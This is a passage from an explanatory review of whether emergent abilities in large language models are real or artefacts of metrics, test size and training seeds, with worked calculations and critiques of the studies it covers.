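A metric that counts mistakes behaves differently. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). This is roughly the token edit distance, the number of tokens that one would have to replace, insert or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. (An appendix to the paper has L(1 − ε), with ε as the probability of an error. That appears to be a slip for Lε, and the main text has the right formula.)

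The table works this through for c = 10⁹, α = −0.5 and answers of five tokens.

| Parameters | Loss per token | p | Accuracy, p⁵ | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.0000001 | 4.8 |
| 10⁹ | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 3.2 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 10¹² | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.2 |

Between 100 million and a billion parameters, the model goes from getting nearly every token wrong to getting more than a third of them right, but its accuracy on whole answers stays below 1 per cent. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to tossing several biased coins. The chance that they all land heads stays tiny until each coin is quite likely to do so, then climbs quickly.

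Since p^L equals exp(−L × loss), requiring five correct tokens instead of one has the same effect as multiplying the loss by five, which under this power law is the same as making the model 25 times smaller. A model with 25 billion parameters therefore gets all five tokens right 37 per cent of the time, as often as a model with one billion gets a single token right. When model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the accuracy curve is the curve for p moved to the right, with the same steepness. Miranda, interviewed in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), points out that the exponential produces a jump even for a one-token answer and expects longer answers to make it worse. Longer answers do make accuracy more sensitive to the loss, but they delay the rise against the logarithm of size without making it steeper. The rise looks sudden because the delay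 brings the flat start of the curve into the range of sizes that researchers train.

How steeply accuracy rises depends on how fast the loss falls. With an exponent of −0.5, accuracy can't rise by more than about 40 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and matching that rise requires an exponent of about −0.93. The same curve gives an accuracy of half a per cent at 6 billion parameters, which agrees with the scores of under 1 per cent for GPT-3 models below that size. A single smooth power law can therefore reproduce the best-known jump in the literature. But the loss on the answers would have to drop by 88 per cent with each tenfold increase in size, far faster than average loss over ordinary text falls. The scaling laws for average loss are not evidence that the loss on sums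 behaves this way.

Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration and do not require it to hold. Later summaries sometimes present it as a result. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues' plots show the underlying loss following a smooth and predictable power law, but for GPT-3's arithmetic they plotted accuracy and edit distance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges in a footnote that its formula's assumption of independent errors is false. A model that fails to carry a one, for example, may get several digits wrong together. If a model gets 37 per cent of tokens right, its accuracy on five-token answers could be anything from zero to 37 per cent, depending on whether its mistakes are spread across all the answers or fall on the same ones. Differences between questions have a similar effect. Suppose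 p, the chance of getting a token right, is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half. The average is 0.5, for which the formula gives an accuracy of 3 per cent, but the true accuracy is 30 per cent. The expected number of wrong tokens is 2.5 either way. A smooth curve for edit distance therefore does not determine the shape of the accuracy curve.

### Too few questions to see small models improve

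The smallest accuracy above zero that a test can record is one divided by the number of questions, which Schaeffer and colleagues call the test's resolution. A test with 100 questions therefore cannot record an accuracy between zero and 1 per cent. In the worked example, the model with a billion parameters has a true accuracy of 0.67 per cent, so its chance of getting all 100 questions wrong is (1 − 0.0067)^100, or about 0.51. About half the time, it would score zero like the model with 100 million parameters, although it is nine times as likely to get each token right. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one correct answer would require about 450 questions for the billion-parameter model and 22 million for the smaller one.

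This explanation complements the one based on the choice of metric, because it keeps exact match and changes only the amount of test data. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, every GPT-3 model they tried scored above chance on arithmetic, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula implies. Berti and colleagues object that the plots have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes the curves look smooth even though accuracy still rises from under 10 per cent to nearly 100. They are right that the large rise remains, but the results on the extra questions refute the claim that small models make no progress before it.

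Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, found a way to raise the resolution without writing new questions. They let a model attempt the same question up to about 100,000 times, stopping once it has succeeded once or twice. If it takes K attempts to reach r successes, they estimate the success rate as r/K. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that success rates were around 1 in 100,000 in small models and rose steadily with model size. They also tested a BIG-Bench task that earlier researchers had cited as a breakthrough, in which the model must name the film represented by a row of emojis. The largest model succeeded 0.26 per cent of the time, which an ordinary test with 100 questions would most likely have recorded as zero.

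A model can have a very low but nonzero success rate without being able to do the task. The sum of two four-digit numbers lies between 2,000 and 19,998, so a blind guess in that range is right about once in 18,000 tries. A model that does slightly better may have learned only roughly how large the answer should be. For a similar reason, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could guess them by luck. Their method does not suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds so often that it hides small improvements.

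Their data allow a direct test of the formula. If accuracy follows p^L with a power-law loss, a plot of log(−log(accuracy)) against log N should be a straight line. The plot was roughly straight for writing programs, for the emoji films and for a task about dates. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, accuracy rose faster than the formula allows. The other three were so hard that the smallest models never succeeded, which left gaps in the data.

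Multiplying together the probabilities of getting each step right cannot explain the acceleration on these five tasks, even if they involve more steps than other tasks. Hu and colleagues prove that when the steps improve at different rates, growth is quick at first, while the easy steps improve, and then slows as the hardest step limits overall success. The evidence for the acceleration itself is limited, since each task had only 20 questions and no model had more than 2.4 billion parameters.

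### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

The central experiment in the mirage paper used the GPT-3 family, including the instruction-tuned InstructGPT models, because outsiders could query it. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the models two solved examples, then asked them to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers by accuracy, performance on results of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. Edit distance grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as they had also predicted.

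This is their best evidence because they held the models' outputs fixed, so any difference between the two plots must come from the scoring. They could not show how the models behave between the sizes they tested. OpenAI offered only four, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last interval covers a 26-fold increase. A sudden improvement within it would look much the same as a gradual one. These wide gaps therefore weaken the evidence for smoothness as well as the original evidence for a jump.

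Berti and colleagues add that the edit-distance curves are irregular for several answer lengths, and that Schaeffer and colleagues judged the match between their formula and the data by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic at all. For example, 4237 + 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, the answer 2724 is only one edit away from correct, though it is off by 7,000.

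That example is a good reason not to grade arithmetic by edit distance, but it is a weaker objection to the experiment. Testing whether a model predicts individual digits better as it grows requires counting digits, and a model that gets four of five digits right is doing something that a model with none right is not. Wei replies that only the right answer matters for a sum. This is a point about which ability people care about, and it is compatible with gradual improvement in predicting individual digits.

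### Which metrics show jumps

The arithmetic results cover two tasks and one family of models. Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench to test whether they generalize. They reasoned that if a model really changes at some scale, the change should appear under every reasonable metric, whereas jumps that come from scoring should be concentrated under a few. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an emergence score, a measure Srivastava and colleagues called breakthroughness. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any apparent emergence. Since a high score is only suggestive, they also used the tasks Wei labelled by hand. Those involved four metrics, and more than 92 per cent of the cases came under multiple-choice accuracy or exact match.

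The figure of 92 per cent means little unless we know how common those two metrics are. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) filtered BIG-Bench for tasks of good quality, and of the 67 that had enough examples and a human baseline, 57 (85 per cent) used multiple choice or exact match. The share in the whole benchmark may differ, but if it is similar, jumps are only slightly more concentrated under the two metrics than they would be if they fell on tasks at random. The count of metrics without jumps has the same weakness. Those 39 metrics include a gender bias score and "targets reached", which can apply to only a few tasks, so jumps had few chances to appear under them.

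The emergence score can miss a large jump and flag a small one. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if it scored above 100. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get an emergence score of just 8.5, because the formula divides the range of 85 points by the typical step between models, which is 10. Most people would call that curve a jump. Five models that score 25.00, 25.01, 25.02, 25.03 and 27.00 per cent get an emergence score of 200 for a rise of two points. The labels assigned by hand avoid this problem, but they depend on the labellers' judgement.

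Schaeffer and colleagues also worry that anyone who looks at enough curves will find some that jump by chance. They put the number of combinations of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench at about a million, from at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. Those numbers multiply to only 88,000, even if every task uses all 40 metrics. The worry is reasonable for single curves from small tests. One of the tasks Wei and colleagues labelled emergent, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so one lucky answer moves the score by about three percentage points. But chance cannot explain why nearly a third of the tasks on the whole list are emergent, or why both GPT-3 and LaMDA show the jump in arithmetic.

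Researchers also disagree about what counts as partial credit. Wei and colleagues had objected in advance that on three tasks where models write text, performance jumped at the same scale under every available metric, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which all give credit to imperfect answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in an appendix that BLEU and a version of ROUGE are sharp metrics. In their simulations, both fall steeply when the error rate per token rises from 5 to 10 per cent. BLEU measures how many sequences of one, two, three and four words a model's text shares with a reference text, then multiplies the results. A three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. A metric can therefore give partial credit and still exaggerate a change. The simulations did not cover BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge similarity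 of meaning, so the reply does not fully answer the objection.

### Multiple-choice questions

Several of the jumps reported in 2022, including the one on MMLU, come from multiple-choice tests, where a model picks one option, so small errors cannot compound as they can in a long answer. For this reason Wei and colleagues called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation". Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice accuracy is also a threshold metric, so it can jump without compounding errors.

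In Zhao's description of the mechanism, an underlying score grows smoothly with scale until it crosses a fixed threshold. Windows on Theory uses the analogy of an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher with training, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises abruptly.

A benchmark, however, has many questions of varying difficulty, and its average score jumps only if many of them flip from wrong to right at about the same scale. Suppose the scales at which questions flip follow a bell curve on a logarithmic axis. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, scale must increase 370-fold for average accuracy to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its full rise. If it is a tenth of an order of magnitude, a 1.8-fold increase is enough. The scoring rule cannot bring the questions that close together, so when a broad test such as MMLU rises steeply, something else must explain why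 so many different questions become answerable at about the same scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their claim about multiple choice on LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. They picked tasks on which its accuracy jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they replaced accuracy with the Brier score. But Berti and colleagues point out that LaMDA's accuracy did not jump on one of the four tasks, matching Swahili and English proverbs, so that task was a poor choice.

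Du and colleagues make the more serious criticism that a model's Brier score can improve even when the model has learned nothing about the questions. On a four-choice test where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75, which is much better, although both models ignore the question. Scores worse than 0.75 therefore reflect how overconfident a model's guesses are more than how much it knows.

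Du and colleagues then calculate the Brier score a model would get on each of the four LaMDA tasks by giving every option equal probability. They assume that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, because the reported values would otherwise be too low. The baselines are 0.25 for the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 for the one with four and 0.16 for the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model beat them. The smaller models all did worse, so their smooth improvement may have come mostly from becoming less confident in their guesses. Du and colleagues take this as support for emergence. It does support an onset at the largest size, but one model that beats the baseline is not enough to show whether the rise is steep.

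The original observation about log-probability has a similar problem. During training, a model may assign higher probability to every option, including the wrong ones, because it is getting better at the language in which they are written. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* tracks the probabilities of both correct and wrong options on six tasks with high breakthroughness. For the larger models, the gap between them began to widen only when accuracy began to rise sharply. The log-probability of the correct option can thus improve for a long time without helping a forecaster predict accuracy. A better continuous measure would compare the correct option with the wrong ones, and Du and colleagues report that jumps on MMLU still appear under measures of that kind.

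### Jumps made to order

If changing the metric can remove a jump, it should also be able to create one. Researchers had not reported abrupt transitions in image-processing networks, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce some by changing only the metric. Miranda describes this last set of experiments as the reverse of the first.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment with autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image into a small number of values and then rebuild it. The networks were trained on a standard collection of small photographs. As the number of values increased, the average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly. The paper then defines a new metric, the share of images with an error below a cutoff. With cutoffs of 0.003 and 0.004, the networks seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to rebuild images.

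Two further experiments used scoring equivalent to exact match. One trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to recognize handwritten characters, and gave credit only if the network classified every image in a short sequence correctly. The other did the same with sets of handwritten digits and a small network called LeNet. The arithmetic is the same as for five-token answers. A network that recognizes half of all digits gets a set of ten right about one time in a thousand, one that recognizes 90 per cent does so 35 per cent of the time, and one that recognizes 99 per cent does so 90 per cent of the time. The formula works better here than for the digits of a sum, because the experimenters chose the digits in a set separately, which makes the errors close to independent.

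These experiments prove that a metric can be enough to make a smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that this happened in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues report the autoencoder effect for particular values of the cutoff. The effect also requires many images to cross the cutoff at about the same network size, just as a jump in the average multiple-choice score requires some uniformity among the test items.

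### What Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim

The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, and its title became better known than its conclusions. Stanford's institute for AI research announced it in an article headed *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which turned the title's question into a statement. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, and they say in their limitations section that the paper should not be read as claiming that large language models cannot have such abilities. They could not rescore the answers of PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which account for many of the cases from 2022, because they could not query those models.

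They also define emergence more narrowly than Wei and colleagues do, as a change that is both sharp and unpredictable. They do not dispute that large models can do things that small ones cannot. They advise researchers who want to forecast performance to prefer metrics that change gradually, and those who need exact match to use enough test questions to measure small models properly.

Other researchers thought this left much unexplained. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, credits the paper with separating the parts of multistep tasks but says that jumps also occur in one-step predictions and under continuous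 metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* later reported such a case, in which training runs still fell into separate clusters of success and failure under a continuous score.

Schaeffer and colleagues allow that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to. They discuss two ways this could happen. Caballero and colleagues suggest that the power law for performance may bend sharply at certain scales. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network learns language as a collection of separate subtasks, and that a larger network gains a new ability once it has learned every subtask that ability requires. In that case, the loss could fall smoothly on average while individual skills appeared all at once.

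## The view that smooth averages hide many separate jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues start from a smooth loss and ask why accuracy jumps, but scaling laws describe only the average loss. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network learns nearly everything in separate jumps. On their account, the total loss looks smooth because it averages over a great many jumps, each tiny compared with the total and each at a different scale.

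### Learning one unit at a time

The model assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible units, or quanta, such as a single fact, a small algorithm or the skill of continuing a numbered list. A network has either learned a unit or not. Some units help with more predictions than others, and a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness, so scaling up adds the next units in that order. The model also assumes that usefulness follows a power law, in which the k-th most useful unit helps predict a share of tokens, p_k, proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

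Suppose that each token depends on exactly one unit, and that the loss on it is b before the network learns that unit and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n units still pays the extra b − a on every token whose unit lies further down the list. Its excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor a, is therefore

excess loss = (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ∝ n^(−α).

The last step approximates the sum by an integral. The total follows a smooth power law in n, although the loss on any single token is always either a or b.

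With α = 1, for example, the first unit is used for 61 per cent of tokens, the tenth for 0.6 per cent and the hundredth for 0.006 per cent. After the model has learned ten units, 5.8 per cent of tokens still have a high loss. That share falls to 0.6 per cent after a hundred units and 0.06 per cent after a thousand. The nth unit removes about α/n of the remaining excess loss. For language models, Michaud and colleagues measure an α of about 0.083, so the thousandth unit would remove less than 0.01 per cent of what remains, which is too little to see on any plot of total loss.

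To turn n into a scaling law, they assume that every unit takes up the same number of parameters. A network with N parameters then learns a number of units proportional to N, and its excess loss falls as N^(−α). They also assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn a unit. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k that involve unit k, so the last unit learned is the one for which D·p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). If the number of training steps needed to learn unit k is proportional to 1/p_k, the exponent for steps is the same as the exponent for data. The model therefore predicts how the exponents for parameters, data and steps should be related, which can be tested.

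This view could also explain why some benchmarks jump and others do not. A score rises steeply if the units it depends on are close together on the list, and gradually if they are spread out.

### Five hundred parity problems

To see whether this could happen in a real network, Michaud and colleagues designed the multitask sparse parity task. The parity of a group of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a one, and its position indicates which of 500 subtasks to solve. The other 100 bits are random. The answer to each subtask is the parity of a fixed set of three of these random bits, and the network has to discover which three. The frequencies of the subtasks follow the assumed power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

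In one experiment, researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The mean loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. The loss on each subtask, however, stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The results for scaling the number of parameters were noisier, perhaps because the initial weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

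Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, compared the average loss with the loss on individual tasks, using a similar set of 64 tasks, each the parity of two bits. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall in the loss on the median task.

These experiments prove that a smooth loss curve can consist entirely of jumps. They do not show that language is like this, because the experimenters chose both the power law for the frequencies and the parity task, which is an extreme case of an all-or-nothing skill. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits still gets only half the answers right, no better than guessing. In language, partial knowledge usually helps. A model that knows half the vocabulary of French predicts French text better than one that knows none.

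### Ten million tokens of ordinary text

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a family of openly available language models from the research group EleutherAI. They recorded the loss of seven models on each of about 10 million tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit the trend, and they left it out of the calculation.

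A plot of the losses on all tokens lacks the two peaks that would appear if text worked like the parity task and each token's loss sat at one of two levels. Losses near zero are by far the most common, and become more so as the models grow, but they contribute little to the average. Most of the average comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. The lack of two peaks rules out only the simplest version of the two-level account, since the levels could differ from token to token and blur the peaks.

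The loss on some tokens drops at one model size and hardly changes at other sizes. On most tokens it drops at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics for this distinction, calling a token monogenic if predicting it depends on a single unit and polygenic if it depends on many, each of which lowers the loss a little.

The tokens with a single sharp drop are weaker evidence for the model than they appear, because the analysis used only one training run per model size, and among 10 million tokens some will show a sharp drop by chance. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest averaging over several seeds to see whether the drops remain.

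The polygenic tokens raise a different problem, because gradual improvement on a token no longer counts against the model if that token may depend on many units. Enough small steps can approximate any falling curve. Michaud and colleagues call the idea that everything a network learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption" and grant that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

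Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the units directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. A token's gradient lists how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each parameter. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same internal mechanism to predict both. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model had to continue a sequence of numbers.

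According to the model, the sizes of these groups should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two agree only very loosely, since an exponent of −1.24 implies that each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the excess loss by 42 per cent, whereas the measured cut is 17 per cent. The stated uncertainty allows any cut from 9 to 64 per cent. The method also assumes that each token depends on one unit, although the loss curves suggest that most depend on several.

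The firmest conclusion is that a smooth scaling law does not prove that a particular jump comes from the metric, because a smooth total can hide jumps in its parts. Nor does it prove that the total is made of jumps, because other researchers have derived power laws without any discrete units. They treat learning as approximating a smooth function that varies in only a few dimensions, which a larger network can follow more closely. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* offers a single theory of the structure of data that covers both explanations. Researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart from the total loss alone, so they have to examine its parts.

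### Beneath the average

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports an example from BERT, a network that fills in missing words. In one experiment, researchers suppressed the attention patterns that BERT normally uses to track grammar. The network then improved in separate breakthroughs, first in predictions that draw on long stretches of text and later in more local ones. The loss on ordinary held-out text fell smoothly throughout.

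Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, addressed the problem of polygenic tokens. A training step moves all the parameters at once, but that movement can be split into separate directions, much as a diagonal walk can be split into a northward and an eastward part. The change in a token's loss is then approximately the sum of each direction's contribution. If a skill corresponds to one direction, the model's learning of that skill should be visible in that direction's contribution, even when other skills are changing the loss on the same token.

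They first tested this on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched positions in the answer, such as the thousands digit. Digits that required a carry never made up more than about half of any of these groups. When they grouped the digits by their curves along single directions, 97 per cent of the digits in one group required a carry. In a network with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, similar groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

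This is good evidence that a smooth curve can hide skills learned at different times, but weaker evidence that each skill arrives abruptly. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a breakthrough as hidden if a curve accelerates most after the average loss has levelled off. Every curve accelerates most somewhere, so a gentle late improvement would also count. The shape of each curve also depends on which directions the researchers choose, and they regard the best choice as an open question.

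### Tests of the quantization model since 2023

The predicted relation between the exponents has not held up well. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The model predicts a smaller exponent for steps because rare units take longer to learn. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal, and finds that it fits published scaling laws better. Equal exponents mean in effect that a network learns new units at a steady rate, however rare they are. The difference is small for language, where the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.077 for steps, given 0.083 for parameters.

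If the usefulness of units falls exactly as 1/k, both models wrongly imply that the loss does not improve with size.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify the units only after training, that these units often do not match any skill a person would recognize, and that the model treats skills as independent and additive. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested that a hierarchy, in which some units depend on others, might be more realistic.

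Minniti and colleagues built that hierarchy into the model. They reason that the time needed to learn a unit is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need the unit and κ measures how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. For example, learning to compute x⁸ is hard from scratch but easy for a network that can already square numbers, because it only has to square three times in a row.

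In their experiments, frequency predicted the order of learning well when the tasks were equally complex (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time). Frequency alone was not enough to predict the order when some tasks built on others. When composite tasks came up 1.1 times as often as the simpler tasks they contained, the networks still learned the simple ones first. When composite tasks came up five times as often, the networks learned most of them first, apparently by a direct route that bypassed the simple ones. A different mixture of training data can therefore change both the units and the order in which networks learn them.

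Minniti and colleagues also generated tasks whose frequencies followed three different power laws and compared the scaling exponents with their theory's predictions. The exponents for parameters were within 6 per cent of the predictions, but those for data were off by 10 to 27 per cent and depended on which part of the curve the researchers fitted. They have not tested the theory on ordinary language and say it is unclear whether all-or-nothing learning extends to complex skills that may develop gradually.

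### Tasks that need several skills

When a task needs several skills at once, a model can acquire most of them with little visible improvement in performance. In some of the composite tasks used by Minniti and colleagues, the answer depends on two parities and is 0 only if both are 1. A network that has learned neither parity can still learn that the answer is 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. If it then learns one parity, it can predict the answer with certainty half the time, because the answer is always 1 when that parity is 0. The other half of the time, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the loss is one bit, so the average loss is half a bit. On one of the tasks, they observed the loss pause at almost exactly this level and then fall sharply when the network learned the other parity.

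A network that always answers 1 is right in 75 per cent of cases, and learning one parity does not improve on that. Accuracy therefore stays at 75 per cent until the network has learned both parities, then rises to 100. As Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, this metric hides the first skill, but the loss itself falls in two abrupt steps.

The same requirement makes the average score over many tasks rise more steeply with scale. Suppose the scales at which models acquire different skills follow a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the skills are independent.

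| Skills each task needs | Scale at which half the tasks succeed | Increase in scale from 10 to 90 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 370-fold |
| 5 | 13 | 50-fold |
| 20 | 67 | 21-fold |

Tasks that need more skills succeed later, because a task succeeds only once its slowest skill is learned. They also succeed within a narrower range, because the point at which the slowest of 20 skills is learned varies less from task to task than it does for a single skill. Even with 20 skills, the rise spans more than an order of magnitude, so requiring many independent skills makes the curve steeper but does not by itself produce a very sharp jump.

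In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) use scaling laws and a statistical model of text to relate a model's loss to its competence at basic skills. They conclude that competence at combinations of skills emerges at "very similar scaling" to competence at the skills themselves, which does not fit the picture of delay described above. If they are right, a model cannot be learning each combination from its own examples, because a thousand skills form about 41 billion sets of four, far too many for the training text to cover adequately. Arora and Goyal call this efficient learning slingshot generalization.

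The main implication of their work for jumps is that many tasks can improve at about the same scale if composite abilities emerge together with their components. That would help to explain how the score on a broad test such as MMLU can rise steeply. Others cite the work to support a different view, that a composite ability cannot emerge before its parts.

### Percolation

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) defines an ability as emergent if performance on several tasks improves nonlinearly at the same time, and this happens as the model learns some structure in the data that all the tasks rely on.

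They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with a grammar, 900 entities (such as "man" or "telephone") and 18,000 properties (such as "tall" or "walk"). The entities and properties were divided into ten classes, and a sentence could combine only those from the same class. The network had to produce valid sentences freely, put scrambled sentences back in order, and write sentences that contained given words. Every batch of training data was new, so the network could not begin by memorizing a fixed training set, which is what networks do in grokking.

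The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it went from almost never to almost always choosing verbs that suited their subjects and objects, and the loss fell sharply. Soon afterwards it improved suddenly at unscrambling sentences and using given words. It took much longer to learn which descriptions suited which entities. Its score on this stayed at 10 to 15 per cent, about what it could achieve by guessing within the grammar and remembering pairs from its training data. The score later climbed to between 30 and 35 per cent, which was too high for memory alone, as the network began to accept valid pairs it had never seen.

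Lubana and colleagues used percolation theory, the study of how separate clusters join up as links are added between points, to explain this last change. In their graph, each entity and each property is a point, and two points are linked if the pair appears in the training data. With few links, the points form many small clusters. With enough links, a single cluster spans much of the graph. Two words in the same cluster are connected through a chain of shared partners, even if they have never appeared together, and the network could use such chains to infer that they belong to the same class.

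The threshold follows from a short argument. Let |E| be the number of entities and |K| the number of properties, and suppose that a fraction p of all possible pairs has appeared. An entity has links to about p|K| properties, and each of those has links to about p|E| entities. Going out and back therefore multiplies the number of entities reached by p²|E||K|. If this factor is below 1, the chain soon dies out. If it is above 1, the chain keeps growing until it takes in a large part of the graph. The threshold is thus

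p_c ≈ 1/√(|E||K|), or about √(|E||K|) linked pairs.

A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, so about 400 of them, or 0.25 per cent, would be enough.

*The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) also connects emergence to percolation, but its points are the algorithms a network could adopt, and a larger network can express more of them. The theory relies on simplified assumptions about how easily a network moves from one algorithm to another, whereas Lubana and colleagues can count the links in their data.

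Since a network sees more pairs as training goes on, Lubana and colleagues predicted that the change would come after a number of steps proportional to √(|E||K|). They kept the number of entities fixed, varied the number of descriptive properties and plotted performance against steps divided by √|K|. The points where generalization began lined up. Quadrupling the number of properties therefore doubled the training needed, while the time to learn the grammar did not change. This tests how the onset moves with the number of properties, but not the predicted number of links itself, and Lubana and colleagues describe the match as qualitative.

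The change they predicted is also not much of a jump. Past the threshold, the score rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so the curve starts rising at a clear point and then climbs steadily. This agrees with the theory, in which the largest cluster grows continuously from zero.

The prediction failed for the task that depends on this knowledge. The training needed before the network began to unscramble descriptive sentences grew in proportion to |K|^1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties required eight times as much training instead of the predicted twice as much. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities, the exponent for unscrambling rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for matching descriptions to entities stayed at 0.5. They suspect that learning to apply the knowledge to the task takes additional training, but they cannot explain either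 exponent for unscrambling.

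## The view that chance between training runs creates the jump

Most curves of performance against scale use one training run per point. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* that many jumps come from this practice. Each run has a seed, a number that determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Near the size at which networks become able to learn a skill, runs that differ only in their seed fall into two clusters, one that has learned the skill and one that has not. The share of successful runs rises gradually with size, but a researcher who trains one run per size sees a failure at one size and a success at the next. The 2026 revision of the paper is titled *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

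### One run per size

Suppose that a failing run scores 0 and a successful one 100 per cent, and that 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of runs succeed at four network sizes. The last three columns of the table show curves that a researcher could get by training one network at each size.

| Size | Mean of many runs | Most common outcome | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Curve 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
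| 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The mean rises by 20 or 30 points at each step, while the most common outcome jumps from 0 to 100 between sizes 2 and 3. Curve 1 jumps at the same place, curve 2 jumps one size later, and on curve 3 the skill appears, disappears and returns. About 71 per cent of single-run curves would jump once and never fall, 25 per cent would fall at least once, and 4 per cent would be flat. None could rise gradually, because each run scores either 0 or 100.

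If chance of this kind caused most of the jumps reported in 2022, larger models should quite often lack skills that smaller models in the same family have. Wei and colleagues' list cannot be used to test this, because they chose curves with clean jumps and set aside those that fitted no pattern.

### Counting and addition

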